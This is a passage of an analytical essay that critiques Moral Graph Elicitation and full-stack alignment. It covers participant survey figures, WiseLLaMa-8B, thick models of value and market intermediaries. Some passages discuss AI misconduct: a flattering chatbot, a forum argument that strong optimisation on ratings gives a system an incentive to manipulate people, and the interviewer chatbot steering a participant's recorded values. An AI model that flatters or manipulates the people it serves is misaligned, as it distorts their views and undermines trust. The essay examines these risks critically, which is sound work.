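The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They typically took 15 minutes, and afterwards answered questions about the process.

| What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
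| Found that the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

People who started with slogans felt as well represented as those who didn't. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies on Pol.is, a website where people post short statements and vote on one another's. Each study had 300 people, and Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant.

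These are good results for a political process, but they mostly measure whether people liked it. A chatbot that restates someone's opinion in nobler language is likely to please them, much as Cheng and colleagues' participants thought a flattering chatbot was fair. An appendix also uses the 89% fairness figure as evidence that people endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but someone can think a vote was fair and still believe that the wrong side won.

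Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values carry over to new situations by showing participants cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. The researchers conclude that the values generalise, but the result is ambiguous. The rates would also have been similar if participants had picked cards at random, or if the cards were so broad that they applied equally well to abortion advice and homework.

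The participants had also never used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike. The institute later trained a small model, WiseLLaMa-8B, on conversations that involve values. For each question, a stronger model worked out what would be wise to attend to and checked that this was constitutive, so the training values came from a model rather than interviews. The institute reports that 78 crowd workers found WiseLLaMa-8B's answers more interesting and novel, and that the model lectured users less, but calls the findings "by no means conclusive".

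It is also unclear how much the format contributes to any success. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that tying each value to a context makes a model less likely to push one value too far. In a forum discussion, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, one commenter replied that a system that optimised hard for text that people rated highly on these values would still have an incentive to manipulate those people. The commenter thought the method works because the language model has learned from ordinary human writing and pursues the values only mildly. This matters because even a slight confusion of means and ends can be disastrous under strong optimisation.

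### Keeping values intact inside institutions

Even an accurate values card would achieve little if the company using it were rewarded for something else. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

Their main example is the wish for connection, which reaches the market as quarterly revenue. Investors can't tell from revenue whether a user had a good talk with a friend or spent an hour scrolling and regretted it, so they reward the company equally for both. Something similar happens in schools when political pressure focuses on test scores. Parents and voters debate how to raise the scores and never discuss aims such as producing creative citizens.

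Edelman and colleagues partly blame the way institutions record values. A preference ranking contains no reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings make this look like a difference in taste, although each side could give reasons that the other could answer. Rankings aren't neutral either, because a researcher has to choose among infinitely many possible comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, the researcher has to know that keeping promises under pressure is relevant.

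Plain text lets people give reasons but leaves too much open to interpretation. Suppose a student gives a take-home exam to an AI instructed to "be helpful to users". The AI could supply the answers, explain the concepts, or refuse so that the student learns, and it could justify any of these as helpful. Text can also contain slogans, or ideas that the AI suggested and the user merely accepted.

Their alternative, which they call thick models of value, restricts what can count as a value without choosing which values people should hold. They describe four kinds of restriction, which would treat the reporter's wish for traffic differently.

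| Requirement | Example | The reporter's wish for traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A value must have the right subject or form | It must be part of living well, which excludes "acquiring wealth" | Fails only if she wants traffic as a means |
| It must be connected to real situations or practices | People must accept it as justifying an action | Passes if her newsroom accepts traffic as a reason to run a story |
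| It must be fit for some basic purpose | Honesty tends to be useful to many people in many settings | Unclear, since one site's readers may come at another's expense |
| It must improve on another value | It corrects an error or balances two values that conflict | Depends on what was wrong with her earlier view |

Moral Graph Elicitation applies the first requirement in its interviews and the fourth in its stories. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few working examples.

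For markets, they propose intermediaries that would bargain for large groups of consumers. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, a podcast interview, Edelman gives the example of 10,000 people who use a chatbot for personal growth. The intermediary would pay the chatbot's maker more if the users grew and less if they didn't. Rutt raises the problem of cereal companies that add sugar because their rivals do, and Edelman replies that such races happen because markets respond to what people buy rather than what they want from life.

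Better information would help, but paying for personal growth would also create an incentive. The chatbot's maker would profit from whatever the intermediary could measure, just as law schools worked on whatever raised their ranking. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to such manipulation as an open problem. On the show, Edelman says he and his colleagues think most about the danger that others will take over their designs and run them badly. He suggests that powerful intermediaries might need to be auditable nonprofits, but doesn't claim to be prepared.

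### Values learned on the job

The interview could help with the reporter. Suppose the chatbot asks how an assistant should help her write headlines, and she says the assistant should bring in more readers. The chatbot asks why, and she explains that the bonus pays for investigations. Her card then leaves out traffic, which is only a means, and lists what she attends to when she investigates. She had never told her friends this because they hadn't asked why she wanted more readers.

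If ten years of bonuses have changed what she values, she will answer the second question differently. She might say that she looks for the moment when a story takes off and for signs that strangers are arguing about it, and that this makes the work worth doing. These policies are constitutive by the paper's definition, because she sincerely considers attending to these things part of living well. The interview can't exclude values that pressure produced, or adaptive preferences.

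Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a rousing speech or a social media campaign can't easily give people a value's pattern of attention, because people become familiar with it only by regularly living by the value. This is plausible for slogans, but a job does give people regular practice. After writing for traffic every day for ten years, the reporter could describe what she attends to in more detail than a colleague who had only just begun to care about public service.

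The stories about wisdom might not catch what the interview missed. Edelman and colleagues hope that theories of moral learning can distinguish a change that a person would endorse on reflection from a drift caused by outside pressure, but GPT-4 could write a good story for a change in either direction. In one, a reporter who wrote to impress other journalists realises that an article is worthless if nobody reads it. In the other, a reporter who chased readers realises that she had really wanted to be useful to them. Both follow the paper's pattern, in which the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one. If the voters worked in newsrooms with similar bonuses, they might choose the first.

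### What the interviewer adds

The published conversation shows how a chatbot can influence the value it records. The participant's card includes loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned, but omits her concern for how others would feel. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more "aligned with your values", and she said yes to both. Edelman and colleagues criticise plain-text methods for treating an AI's suggestions as proof of what users value, and this interview is open to the same criticism.

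The participant could have edited her card, which is some protection. But people may accept a card because it describes a better version of themselves, and their approval doesn't show who thought of it.

The influence may be stronger in the stories. GPT-4 picked pairs of values that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other, then wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. In its 2023 report, which counted fewer edges than the later paper, the Meaning Alignment Institute had enough votes to consider 71 edges and dropped only 2 because voters disagreed about the direction. This agreement is weaker evidence if every voter had just read a story favoring one direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that model bias could affect the stories, and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts from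 participants' conversations instead. Showing half the voters an equally persuasive story about the reverse change would also test for this influence.

A commenter in the forum discussion asked what would happen to the results if the researchers varied the process in other sensible ways. If another model or a differently worded interview produced different cards from the same people, the cards would partly reflect the interviewer.

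### Ideals people don't act on

The chatbot asks about real choices partly to stop people from reciting ideals. But in the abortion case, the participant described only one choice, and in it she would have acted against the value on her card. She may have changed, and her present view may deserve more weight than what she would have done when she was frightened. Giving it more weight means judging her values by what she endorses on reflection rather than by how she behaves, much as Kleinberg and colleagues side with the reflective self. The interview alone can't show whether she would follow the value if she were frightened again.

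The question is also about what ChatGPT should consider, so the reporter can say that an assistant should mention the 37 safe taps without losing a bonus. That may make her answer more honest, or her answer may be like her vote for a press code that she doesn't follow. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a person in the same situation.

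Some people might also lie. Klingefjord and colleagues claim protection only against well-meaning participants, and leave malicious ones to other measures. Rutt suggests that software agents acting for people would lie about their values to get a better deal. Edelman replies that checks on identity and reputation will be necessary, and that many others are already working on them. He is more interested in cases where both sides gain from being understood. But incentives distort what people say mainly when one side gains from being misunderstood.

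### Who decides what counts

The filter can also remove things that people sincerely care about. Someone who says that abortion is murder may be repeating a slogan, or she may be stating her most serious moral belief. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts disappear once people look past their slogans to the values behind them. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes in a footnote that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and that the chatbot then tends to find "something else that really matters to the user". In such cases, two people may agree because the chatbot has led them to talk about something other than what they disagreed on.

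Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some disputes are about who wins and who loses. They expect these to show up as loops in the graph, where A is wiser than B, B than C, and C than A. They found one small loop and ignored its edges. For such disputes they suggest voting or giving people separate models. They also recognise that a method tested on Americans may not work as well in countries such as Nigeria or China.

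Edelman and colleagues compare their restrictions to a grammar, which limits how people can say things but not what they say. Klingefjord defends the idea in a forum comment by pointing out that we learn nothing substantial about how someone wants to live from their preference for brownies over cookies. Most people would agree, but harder cases require judgement. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had two people independently sort a sample of answers by the values they expressed, the agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

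Rutt asks how the designers of such a grammar can avoid building their own values into it. Edelman would test it on examples, checking that it can express things people already recognise as values and can't express things they don't. The test would reveal an obvious mistake, but it depends on people agreeing about the examples, and they may disagree about some, such as traffic.

He also suggests a way to tell values from tastes, which is to ask whether a person would welcome guidance from someone wiser. People who like vanilla don't want to be taught to choose a better flavour, but someone learning to hire staff may want a mentor who does it better. The reporter might welcome an editor who was better than her at attracting traffic, so her wish for traffic would count as a value. She might also welcome an editor who was better at ignoring traffic, and the test gives no reason to prefer either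 one.
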